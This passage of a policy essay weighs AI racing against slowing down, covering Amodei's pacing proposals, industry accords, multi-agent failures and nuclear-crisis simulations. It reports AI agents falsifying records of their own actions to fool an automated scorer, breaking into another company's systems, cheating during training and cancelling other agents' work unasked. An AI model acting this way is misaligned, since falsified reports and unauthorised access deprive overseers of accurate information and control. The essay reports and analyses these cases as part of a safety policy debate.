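But researchers could have anticipated much of what went wrong at OpenAI without such models. They had known for at least a decade that AI systems find unintended ways to earn their rewards. OpenAI recalls an old experiment in which an agent playing a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the course. With more time in 2023, companies could have secured their research systems, brought in outside evaluators and decided who may halt an experiment. Governments could have started writing laws that Amodei was still proposing at the end of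 2026. A pause might have been a good time for this slower work, even if it was a poor time to study deception.

The argument also no longer supports moving fast once there are models worth studying. Amodei himself uses it to argue for slowing down, since he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. The argument doesn't require any particular country to come first either, because researchers can learn from a strong model whoever built it, provided that its developer gives them access.

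Many in the industry also hope that AI will do much of the safety research. Some evidence from security supports this. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and that its models found many of them. But people can confirm a security flaw by testing it, and it is much harder to confirm that a more capable successor has the goals its developers intended. An AI that misjudges those goals may still write a persuasive report.

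The Hugging Face incident gives some reason to worry about such reports. At least a fifth of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied expressed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records contained falsified passages, all small. Their target was an automated scorer rather than people, but a company might well use an automated scorer to judge thousands of safety experiments. If the company gave similar agents an alignment problem that nobody knows how to solve, they might return something that only looked like a solution. Checking the work would take people and time, which are scarce in a race.

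Automated safety research also helps only if the developer assigns its AI to safety. Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example, gives safety researchers a short head start with a new model. During the wait, staff may use the model for safety and security work but not to make future models more capable.

### Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He feared that this recursive self-improvement could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He thought a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could have caused a catastrophe, and noted that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies,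 including his own.

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm that they have done so, while training continues. His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. The first is for each leading company to admit embedded evaluators. The second is for companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, though some of that coordination would be legally difficult without government support. The third is for democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify the other's compliance.

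The plan addresses the problem that no company can use the national lead to slow down on its own. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all slow down by three months, none of them loses its place to the others. Evaluators inside the companies could also check whether a delay is real, which would answer the question Archimedes asked.

In November, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for American legislation, which Parekh summarises. Companies would assess risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally, and government or licensed testers could block training as well as release. Evaluators inside the companies would be mandatory. The waiting period would limit recursive self-improvement, and a company could not train or deploy a model above certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security. The rules on training and internal use matter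 because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test.

Anthropic has voluntarily taken several of these steps, besides delaying its next model and adopting the shorter wait. It moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving over 100 more. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its software for detecting misuse improves.

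Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested a different way to set the pace, in which companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss figures in reply, but cautioned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, for example, so a company could stop at the limit and keep making its model more capable in that later stage. OpenAI saw cheating and forbidden communication increase during reinforcement learning before the incident.

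One advantage of Pachocki's approach over a pause of fixed length is that a company has to show results by reaching a milestone before it resumes. A company that promises only to wait six weeks can resume even if it has learned nothing. Someone still has to choose the milestone and judge whether the company has met it.

### The White House accord

At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia attended the meeting. It counts four layers of oversight and says Washington was considering whether to give them legal force. As signed, the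 accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

The accord could still reduce accidents. An auditor might have asked OpenAI why its monitor did not cover the tests in which models had the fewest restrictions. And because the leading American companies signed together, each can accept an audit without falling behind the others. But these commitments concern how companies check their work and don't slow anyone down. They are also voluntary, so a company that falls behind can abandon them just when it is most tempted to cut corners.

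### Objections to the plan

Häggström, a mathematician who wants companies to stop, thinks Amodei's plan is far too weak. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little is no substitute for stopping. He calculates that if six more generations of models lead to an AI nobody can control, Anthropic's 14-day waits would delay the disaster by 84 days.

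On the same assumption, the legal wait of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two Amodei hopes for. The real gain would be smaller, because people and older models could keep improving AI during each wait. Häggström's objection therefore applies most strongly to what Anthropic is willing to do alone. He believes a company on course to destroy the world should do whatever it can to delay that, whether or not its competitors follow.

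RogerDearnaley, another commenter under StanislavKrym's post, defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. Suppose the company believes that AI has about an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only about 60% if another company does. By those figures, stopping would make a bad outcome more likely. The reasoning is valid if the figures are right, but every company can believe that it is the careful one. A company that skips enough safety work to win may also reduce its own chance to 60%. And the calculation assumes that the other companies would carry on unchanged, while people who favour stopping hope that it would alarm the public and bring in governments.

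Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed legislation but criticises Anthropic's strategy of leading by example. He thinks the company is racing to superintelligence so that others will copy its safety practices, which are still badly inadequate. If he is right, competitors are copying both Anthropic's speed and its inadequate safety practices.

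Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all and notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A general slowdown could help a leader stay ahead, which is a reason to distrust Anthropic as the author of the rules, but not necessarily to reject the rules. The November version partly answers Karpf by letting government or licensed testers block Anthropic's own models.

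Some people also object because they think slowing down is a mistake. Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported Amodei within hours of the September essay, but that Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, did not, and that Washington then called the idea a hoax. Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson objected that the United States would lose its edge over China.

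That objection has some force. A six-week delay would leave most of a six-month lead, but if each new generation of American models were delayed by 60 to 90 days, two or three generations would use it up. Amodei wants an extra year or two, which is also longer than the lead he thinks America usually has. He proposes to slow China through export controls and to seek an agreement with it. Mowshowitz agrees that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. If those other ways fail, American companies could take a few months for safety before Chinese models caught up, but probably not a year.

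## Harm from many AI systems acting on one another

Some failures appear only when AI systems interact, for example when two firms' pricing programs respond to each other, or when hundreds of copies of one model work on the same task. The result can be bad for everyone even if each system does what its owner wants. A company that takes longer to test its next model will mostly test that model in isolation, and the extra time won't reveal these failures unless someone tests the systems together. A lead over a rival country helps only if it changes how the systems interact.

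### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides these failures into three kinds. In miscoordination, systems with the same goal fail to achieve it together. In conflict, systems with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. In collusion, systems that ought to compete, such as those of rival shops, cooperate instead.

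To demonstrate miscoordination, researchers trained one driving model on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Either rule works if everyone follows it, but together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

As an example of conflict, Hammond and colleagues cite a test in which language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the best models kept the resource from running out only 54% of the time. When one agent took too much, others often took more.

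Their example of collusion comes from German petrol stations, many of which adopted software in 2017 that adjusts prices in response to competitors and other conditions. Profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations, giving the owners the profits they wanted at drivers' expense. The researchers who studied the stations suspect that the programs had learned to avoid undercutting each other.

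The driving test used GPT-3.5 models, which are long out of date. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI gets better at communicating. But conflict and collusion may get worse, because a more capable pricing program is better at learning that high prices are profitable.

### The flash crash of 2010

The best-known case of fast programs amplifying one another's behaviour happened on 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. That afternoon, an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a commissioner at the futures regulator, puts their value at over $4 billion.

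The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. This rule is sensible on an ordinary day, because high volume usually means there are plenty of buyers.

High-frequency traders, whose computers trade within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first but began selling them about ten minutes later. According to The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010), these sales raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster.

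If 100,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program tries to sell 9,000 in the next. If the traders' computers pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 200,000, it tries to sell 18,000, even though no new investor wants to buy. Something like this happened at the worst moment of the crash. High-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings, according to the official report quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

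Chilton's conclusion that there was "no one culprit" was a little too generous, because a British trader later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market with fake orders, some of them placed that day. But fake orders alone do not explain why the selling accelerated, and both the selling program and the traders' computers were following their instructions.

The exchange's safeguard then halted E-mini trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. The halt worked because one exchange had authority over everyone trading the contract, whereas two armies have no such authority over them both.

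### Teams of AI agents

Modern AI agents can read instructions and discuss a problem, which the programs of 2010 could not do. Two recent experiments suggest that these abilities do not make agents reliable in groups.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) compared a single agent with a team of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task they had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 a patient on average. These goals conflict because, with treatment at $4,000 and discharge at $500, catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients costs at least $1,445 a patient. The experiment therefore measured how much safety the agent and the team each gave up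 to save money.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A developer therefore can't tell from one task how a team will behave on another, or assume that a better model will make a better team.

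The main explanation is diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to fix the problem once they noticed it. These differences accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but less in the news task. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that keeping to an assigned job is often good behaviour, since an agent that rewrites others' work can also do damage.

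Letting the agents chat or review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with the power to change any part of it, and have the manager write down the safety requirements first. The experiment tested only Claude models, so other companies' agents may behave differently, and another Claude model judged the transcripts.

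All the agents in that experiment worked for one owner. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, published in October, studied agents that served different people and shared something scarce. They ran 77 scenarios in four settings, using up to five models, and compared a single agent serving everyone with teams in which each person had their own agent. Results for two Claude models in three of the settings were as follows:

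| What the agents shared | Measure | One agent for everyone (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) | One agent each (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| A queue for adding code to a project | Share of the best possible value | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| A full clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time, displaced patient rebooked | 84% / 74% | 71% / 65% |

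In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one person made a special request. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. In the teams, the agent that placed the order had almost always received the request, but it often ordered before reading its messages.

Other problems appeared with the computing budget. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other agents' jobs without asking. Groups usually scored higher when this happened, so judging agents by the group's output can reward them for interfering with one another's work.

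The failures were often fixable. When Paliskara and colleagues told every clinic agent to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending a call, the success rate rose to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5. Both rates are well above those for the single agent, although it did not get the new instructions. So separate agents can do well if they follow good common rules. But the experimenters wrote these rules for every agent, and it is much less obvious who would write them for the agents of rival companies, let alone rival armies.

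### Simulated crises

Governments that keep people in control of nuclear weapons might still take advice from AI, and the advice each side gets would then affect the information the other side's AI receives next.

In the 21 simulated crises of *AI Arms and Influence*, each of the three models that played the leaders used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of its games. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender.

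The simulation also included accidents, which occasionally replaced a leader's choice with a more violent one. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one. Models launched all-out nuclear war three times, twice by accident. A small error does the most harm when two sides have already pushed each other close to all-out war. In both accidental launches, GPT-5.2 had already chosen an extreme step, such as a final nuclear warning, and the accident turned it into a full attack.

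The games may exaggerate the danger, because they all began in a crisis and had a winner, and some set a deadline that made losing final. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for single recommendations in 151 scenarios, most of them about crises or conflicts, and collected about 380,000 answers. On the questions about escalation, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8% and 23% of the time. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats, and no model recommended nuclear use in more than 1.9% of its answers.

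But a crisis involves many decisions. The simulated crises averaged nearly 16 turns. If a model had an 8% chance of choosing a nuclear option on each turn, independent of earlier turns, it would have a 71% chance of choosing one at least once in 15 turns. Real turns aren't independent, and a test of single answers can't show whether the other side's moves would raise or lower the chance.

The same model also often gave different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers matched on only 43% of the questions about escalation. This inconsistency would make it hard for a government to predict what its own AI adviser will recommend, or what a rival's will.

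### Gradual disempowerment

Interactions among AI systems can also cause harm slowly. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their economies and governments through many small steps, without a hostile AI or a sudden leap in AI abilities.

Suppose ten banks have a person check every loan application their software rejects, which takes two days. One bank drops the check, answers customers in a minute and wins business, so the others follow. No bank ends up with a larger market share, but applicants can no longer explain themselves to a person. The regulator now faces millions of instant decisions and buys its own AI to supervise them. A bank that wanted to bring back human checks would lose customers and have to find people who still knew how to do them.

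Each step makes sense to whoever takes it, but the danger comes from many institutions taking such steps at once. If companies and governments no longer needed ordinary people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, those people might still vote, but they would have much less bargaining power.

This is mostly an argument about incentives, and nobody has measured how far such a process has gone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. People may well interrupt it. Customers can demand a human, unions can strike, and a parliament can require all ten banks to restore the check, so that no bank is at a disadvantage from restoring it alone. The likelihood of the slow form depends on whether people respond in such ways before they lose the power to do so.

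Going slower than China would not solve this by itself, because the banks are competing with each other and could do all of it with existing models. But a government that believes every delay helps a rival has less reason to impose the rule that would protect the banks from their own competition.

### What racing would change

To deter a rival, a country has to keep up with it, and if the rival automates its forces, keeping up may mean automating too. Suppose two military systems each answer the other's last move with one that is 20% stronger. After ten moves, the force used is about six times what it was at the start. If each answer is 20% weaker, the force falls to about a tenth of its starting level. Faster moves give people less time to stop an escalation, though they don't determine whether one happens. Ten moves take ten days at one move a day, or ten minutes at one move a minute.

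A country can't rule out escalation by carefully testing its own system at home, either. A restrained system that answers each move at 90% of its strength will still be drawn into a growing exchange if its opponent answers at 130%. To discover this beforehand, the two countries would have to test their systems against each other, or at least describe them honestly, which countries racing for an advantage are unlikely to do.

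The defensive-advantage argument has a similar problem if the defence reacts automatically. A program that strikes back at suspected hackers could set off the other side's program, particularly if it has identified the wrong attacker. Defenders can use AI to fix flaws in their own software without creating another fast loop, because a fix does not respond to anyone, but they should be much more cautious about letting AI retaliate.

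Norms are more promising, because the problem is often a missing common rule. A leader could even help, because if nearly everyone uses American agents, those agents can all follow one convention. But if the United States and China each race to spread their own convention, they could recreate the driving experiment, with two sets of agents that work well separately but badly together. For such conventions, agreement between the two countries usually matters more than which of them wrote the rule.

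A common convention is not enough where interests conflict. Hammond and colleagues suggest compulsory pauses when interacting systems go outside set limits, like the pause that stopped the E-mini crash. They also suggest limiting how many agents interact and how often they update. Each of these measures slows the systems down, and a military would accept them only if it believed the other side had too. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that there is currently no way to verify that an advanced model will not make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Governments might still be able to verify something simpler, such as whether a system has a working pause.

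Preemption is the exception, because it could remove one source of the danger. If a single country dominated all others, rival states would no longer have AI-run armies that could provoke each other. Paliskara and colleagues' main result gives this some support, since one agent that served everybody usually did better than separate agents.

That agent did better partly because the experimenters had told it to serve everybody. A victorious government might serve only itself, and its power would be very hard to check. The government would also still run millions of agents. The teams that missed sepsis cases had one owner and one underlying model, and so did many of the agents that joined forces against Hugging Face. Winning would end the interaction between states, but the winner's own systems would interact on a larger scale than before. Until somebody won, the race would make the interaction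 between states faster and more hostile.

### One developer or several

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, is wary of limiting AI development to a few developers, or one, as a way to avoid dangerous interactions between systems. In the informal essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he worries about policies that reduce competition among AI providers or restrict the best models to a chosen few, because a small group could control everyone else. Failures inside a closed laboratory or a secret military project are also easier to miss than failures in a product that millions of people use.

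Barak also takes interaction seriously. His best guess at how AI could turn out badly is a "hot mess", a combination of problems with no single cause, which he compares to the start of the First World War. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI, then a terrorist attack using AI leads the US government to reserve new models for national security and the laboratories themselves. China responds with its own secret programme. Eventually one side thinks it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first. In this story, restricting access makes the race more dangerous because neither side can see what the other has.

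Having several developers could also make AI less uniform. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents, all copies of one model, that had to divide their requests between two resources. When all nine agents in a group saw the same number, none of the 24 groups completed all eight possible jobs, and in 17 of them every agent chose the same resource. When each agent saw a different number, this small variety stopped them from all making the same choice, and nine groups completed all eight jobs. Models from different companies might naturally provide such variety, though less of it if the companies train their models on each other's outputs.

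But competition also pushes developers to hurry. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, dividing the same resources among more companies raised the risk of doom. On the much older question of how the number of rival states affects stability, *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) cites a classic argument that a world with two great powers is more stable, and another that a world with many is more prone to conflict. Neither argument supports the idea that adding rivals makes states safer.

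Barak's case is therefore stronger for companies than for countries. A government can let five companies compete and still require all of them to pass the same tests, use compatible safety rules and stop their agents when something goes wrong. It can also set the pace for all five. Five countries have no government above them, so they would have to agree on such rules among themselves.

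## Which risks the case for racing mentions and which it leaves out

Critics often accuse racing's supporters of discussing only the dangers that a lead could reduce. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told Chen that Washington was so focused on containing China that safety and long-term risks were "in danger of being pushed aside". Rendall and colleagues call an analysis "drastically incomplete" if it ignores the chance that people will lose control of superintelligence.

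One way to test the accusation is to look at what supporters of racing have said about each kind of risk. They may not mention it, mention it and dismiss it, use it as a reason to lead, or propose to deal with it by some means other than speed. Eight prominent examples show how people make the case, but the sample is too small and selective to show how often they leave a risk out.

### Four texts from 2023 to 2025

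Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, published *Why AI Will Save the World* in 2023. In a line that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, he wrote that the "single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance" and the West does not. He discussed misalignment but dismissed the fear that AI will decide to kill everyone as a category error, arguing that a machine isn't alive and doesn't want anything. He took misuse more seriously and proposed addressing it with existing criminal law and AI that helps defenders.

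Later events have undermined his argument that AI won't be misaligned because it isn't alive. The agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't alive, but they still broke into another company's computers in pursuit of something nobody had asked for. Whether such behaviour could ever threaten everyone is a separate question.

Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on alignment at OpenAI and gave the subject a long chapter in his 2024 essays. He thinks that controlling AI much smarter than people is an unsolved but solvable problem, and that an intelligence explosion would make it much harder. He sees this difficulty as another reason to lead, since a country comfortably ahead could use part of its lead to work on safety.

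The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission left the danger out when it recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024. The recommendation asks Congress for money and multiyear contracts for AI companies, and sets no condition on safety. Although it is very short, it is detailed enough to specify what priority the defence secretary should give to the project's supplies.

The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, but it addresses several risks by means other than speed. It calls for government testing of frontier models for national security risks. It would also require institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers, and it proposes research on how to interpret and control AI systems. The plan presents this research mainly as a way to make AI reliable enough for defence and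 other uses where lives are at stake, and says much less about systems with goals of their own.

### A policy paper and three politicians in 2026

The other four examples are Anthropic's May 2026 paper on competition with China and September 2026 remarks by Donald Trump, Mike Johnson and Scott Bessent. For comparison, the last row of the table covers Dario Amodei's September essay on slowing down.

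| | Misuse | Adversary aggression | Accident | Misalignment | Emergent interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May | Reason to lead | Reason to lead | Reason to lead (a close race discourages safety measures) | Not mentioned | Reason to lead (competitive pressure on firms and governments) |
| Trump | Not mentioned | Reason to lead | Not mentioned | Dismissed | Not mentioned |
| Johnson | Not mentioned | Reason to lead | Not mentioned | Other measure: auditors and transparency | Not mentioned |
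| Bessent | Not mentioned | Reason to lead | Other measure: company liability, alerts between governments | Other measure: company liability | Not mentioned |
| Amodei, September | Other measure: slower progress | Reason to lead | Other measure: evaluators who report incidents | Other measure: slower progress, evaluators | Other measure: slower progress |

The politicians were mostly answering reporters' questions, so it means little that they didn't cover all five risks. Anthropic's paper is long enough that its omissions are more significant. It refers to "a range of risks" that call for engagement with China, but never names misalignment or the loss of control over AI. It also attributes the pressure to skip safety measures to Chinese companies being close behind, and does not mention the pressure American companies put on one another.

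Trump's row is partly a guess, because he didn't name a particular harm. Superville and Tang report that he complained to reporters about "things that won't happen". He was responding to Amodei's call for a slowdown, so those things probably include AI escaping human control. He conceded that "we can put guardrails" but didn't say what they would be. In a later post, quoted by Pringle (2026) in *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*, he wrote that the government already had "tremendous" power over AI companies and that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

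Johnson, the Speaker of the House, wanted safety measures so that AI "doesn't run away". Two days later, in remarks reported by Reuters, he suggested independent auditors and more transparency from developers. He ruled out a moratorium because of China but added that companies could regulate themselves, saying "If they want to slow it down, they should." The argument about China applies equally to a voluntary slowdown, since a six-month delay would shorten the American lead by the same amount whether Congress ordered it or the companies chose it. Johnson must have expected few companies to slow down, or trusted them to judge better than Congress how much delay the country could risk.

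Bessent, the Treasury secretary, changed his emphasis most. In early September he said that if China pulled away in AI "nothing else would matter" and there would be "no day after tomorrow", according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). Taken literally, this would make every other risk irrelevant to how fast America should go. But an AI that killed everyone would also leave no future, and within two weeks Bessent was discussing that possibility.

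He told Curi and Caputo in a statement that he expected his talks with China to cover both open-weight and closed models. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that his proposal for incident alerts left out chip export controls. On 21 September he told CNBC that companies could not both warn of a 10% chance of an "extinction-level event" and ask the government to take over their liability. He held OpenAI's management responsible for the attack on Hugging Face and said that AI companies "can slow down any time they want to".

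### Mentioning a risk without counting it

Most of these supporters of racing mention the dangers that a lead can't directly reduce. Even Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, write that many of its proponents grant that AGI carries substantial risks. A fairer criticism is that supporters often base the pace of development on the threat of adversary aggression and leave the other risks to separate measures that must not endanger the country's lead.

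Suppose racing would cut the chance of Chinese domination from 20% to 10% and raise the chance of losing control of AI from 5% to 10%. Someone who counts only domination sees a gain of 10 percentage points. If losing control is equally bad, the net gain is 5 points. If it is three times as bad, racing does more harm than good, because the 5-point increase counts as 15 points against a gain of 10.

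Suppose audits would halve the risk of losing control at either speed. Racing then adds only 2.5 points to that risk, which count as 7.5, so racing is slightly better overall. A supporter of racing who proposes audits may therefore have a good answer to the objection. But that answer depends on audits working as well during a race as they would at a slower pace, and none of the politicians explained why they would.

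Bessent's measure, liability, gives a company a reason to prevent accidents it could afford to pay for, but it works less well for larger accidents. If a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $200 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $10 billion because it can lose at most what it is worth. If an accident caused human extinction, no court would be left to award damages.

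Promised measures may also never happen. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on aligning superintelligence and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024 and, according to a press report, had broken the promise about computing power.

A measure is stronger if it can delay the leader. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that the largest models be required to undergo testing by qualified outsiders for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. An American government with this power would sometimes have to slow down an American company, which would suggest that it was weighing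 the risk in its decisions as well as mentioning it.

### Whether opponents neglect aggression

Opponents of racing can make the opposite error and overlook the risk that a hostile government will use AI to attack or coerce others. Slowing down does not by itself prevent this, and may even make the slower country more vulnerable if it loses its lead.

The 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause that included "all key actors" but did not name a rival country or explain what to do if one refused. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute that organised the letter, addressed this problem more fully in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He proposed limits on the computing power used to train and run AI, with features built into chips to help governments verify that others were complying.

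The academic critics take aggression into account. Katzke and Futerman argue from the premise that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also accept, for part of their argument, that a hostile state with such an advantage would be a grave threat. They want to reduce it through cooperation and perhaps deterrence.

They may still give too little weight to smaller attacks. Their list of catastrophic risks covers events that could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. World domination by a hostile government would qualify, but a successful Chinese attack on Taiwan aided by better AI probably would not. A defence ministry has good reason to worry about the smaller attack, and a modest AI lead is more likely to help prevent it than to prevent world domination.

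Rendall and colleagues list three dangers of a race, the first of which is being overtaken by a rival. They count this against racing because at most one country can win and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States. But slowing down does not make a country more likely to win. The danger is a reason not to race only if some other course would protect the loser better, or if racing makes a rival try harder. They believe racing may have that effect, and they judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If that changed, their advice to concentrate on safety and avoid provoking a race would offer much less protection against aggression.

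Amodei has acknowledged this problem in his own proposal. Qi reports that he told CBS News the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down. He proposes limiting the slowdown and restricting China's access to chips. Someone who wants a longer pause needs a different answer, such as an agreement with verification, and should say how much of the lead would be lost if the agreement failed.

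Chinese critics of American policy leave out a risk too. Chen rightly argues in Global Times that declaring a winner would not make shared risks disappear. But the article treats American fear of China as anxiety about competition and doesn't discuss whether China's neighbours might have reason to fear a Chinese army with better AI. It also doesn't suggest that China should slow down, and it quotes Ma Jihua as saying that the United States will not constrain China's progress.

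### Why supporters might leave a risk out

Anthropic wrote about AI for different purposes within a few months, which makes its publications useful to compare. Its May paper on China didn't mention loss of control. In June its head wanted mandatory tests for that risk, and in September he put it first in a list of AI's risks. The company had warned of the danger for years, so it can't have overlooked it in May or thought it negligible.

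The most likely reason for this omission is the May paper's subject and its intended readers, policymakers who probably wanted to know what tighter controls would do about China. Still, someone who read only that paper would learn that a close race discourages caution, but not that the leading American systems might escape control.

Another innocent explanation for leaving out shared harms is that they give no reason to prefer one winner to another. A supporter of American leadership can reasonably omit them when the question is whether America or China should be ahead. The omission becomes serious when the conclusion is that America should go faster, because shared harms matter to that decision.

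Even shared harms can depend on who wins, if some developers are more careful than others. In his November essay, Amodei argues that the chance of disaster from building AI is not fixed. He writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back. Anthropic made a similar argument about misuse in May, when it compared the safeguards of Chinese and American models. It could have extended the argument to misalignment, but readers might then have asked how careful American developers were.

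Money is a less innocent explanation. Karpf notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in September and was talking of a potential market worth $30 trillion. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, OpenAI has used competition with China to argue against rules on copyrighted material. Looser rules might help an American company train a better model, but they would also save it a great deal in licence fees. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who wrote in August 2026 of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Meta's business would benefit from both the faster innovation and the slower rivals.

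Commercial interest does not explain the argument in September, however, when the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower progress and politicians who did not sell AI models refused. Pringle reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told Fortune it would be "insane" not to change how companies work and have governments put guardrails around the technology.

The Chinese experts interviewed by Qi also see self-interest in calls for a slowdown. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called them a story that protects the interests of capital, and Ma predicted that no company would actually slow down. The training delays at OpenAI and Anthropic count against Ma's prediction. In any case, if self-interest can explain both calls to hurry and calls to slow down, it doesn't help much to predict which risks someone will leave out.

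*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, separates the risks of describing AI development as a race from the risks of actually racing. The description can do harm even if nobody is racing yet, because it encourages countries to see each other as threats and makes it harder to cooperate or think carefully about the technology. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested presenting AI instead as a shared project for the global good.

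*When the chips are down* (2026), which he later wrote with three colleagues, also looks at who promotes the idea, and describes people in the technology industry as "power brokers" in the US-China race. This fits the commercial explanation, but calling it a race may matter even when nobody profits from doing so. In an ordinary race, whoever finishes first has won. If Trump thinks of AI in this way, "whoever wins AI wins" is true by definition, and it is hard to imagine a country coming first and being worse off for it. Anthropic expects a contest without a finish line, which can also harm everyone in it.

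Finally, supporters of racing may leave out some risks because they think those risks are very small. Critics should dispute that judgement rather than complain of neglect. Andreessen gave a reason for dismissing misalignment, which other people can examine. Trump gave no reason for his assurance that the feared things won't happen, which came about two months after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company.

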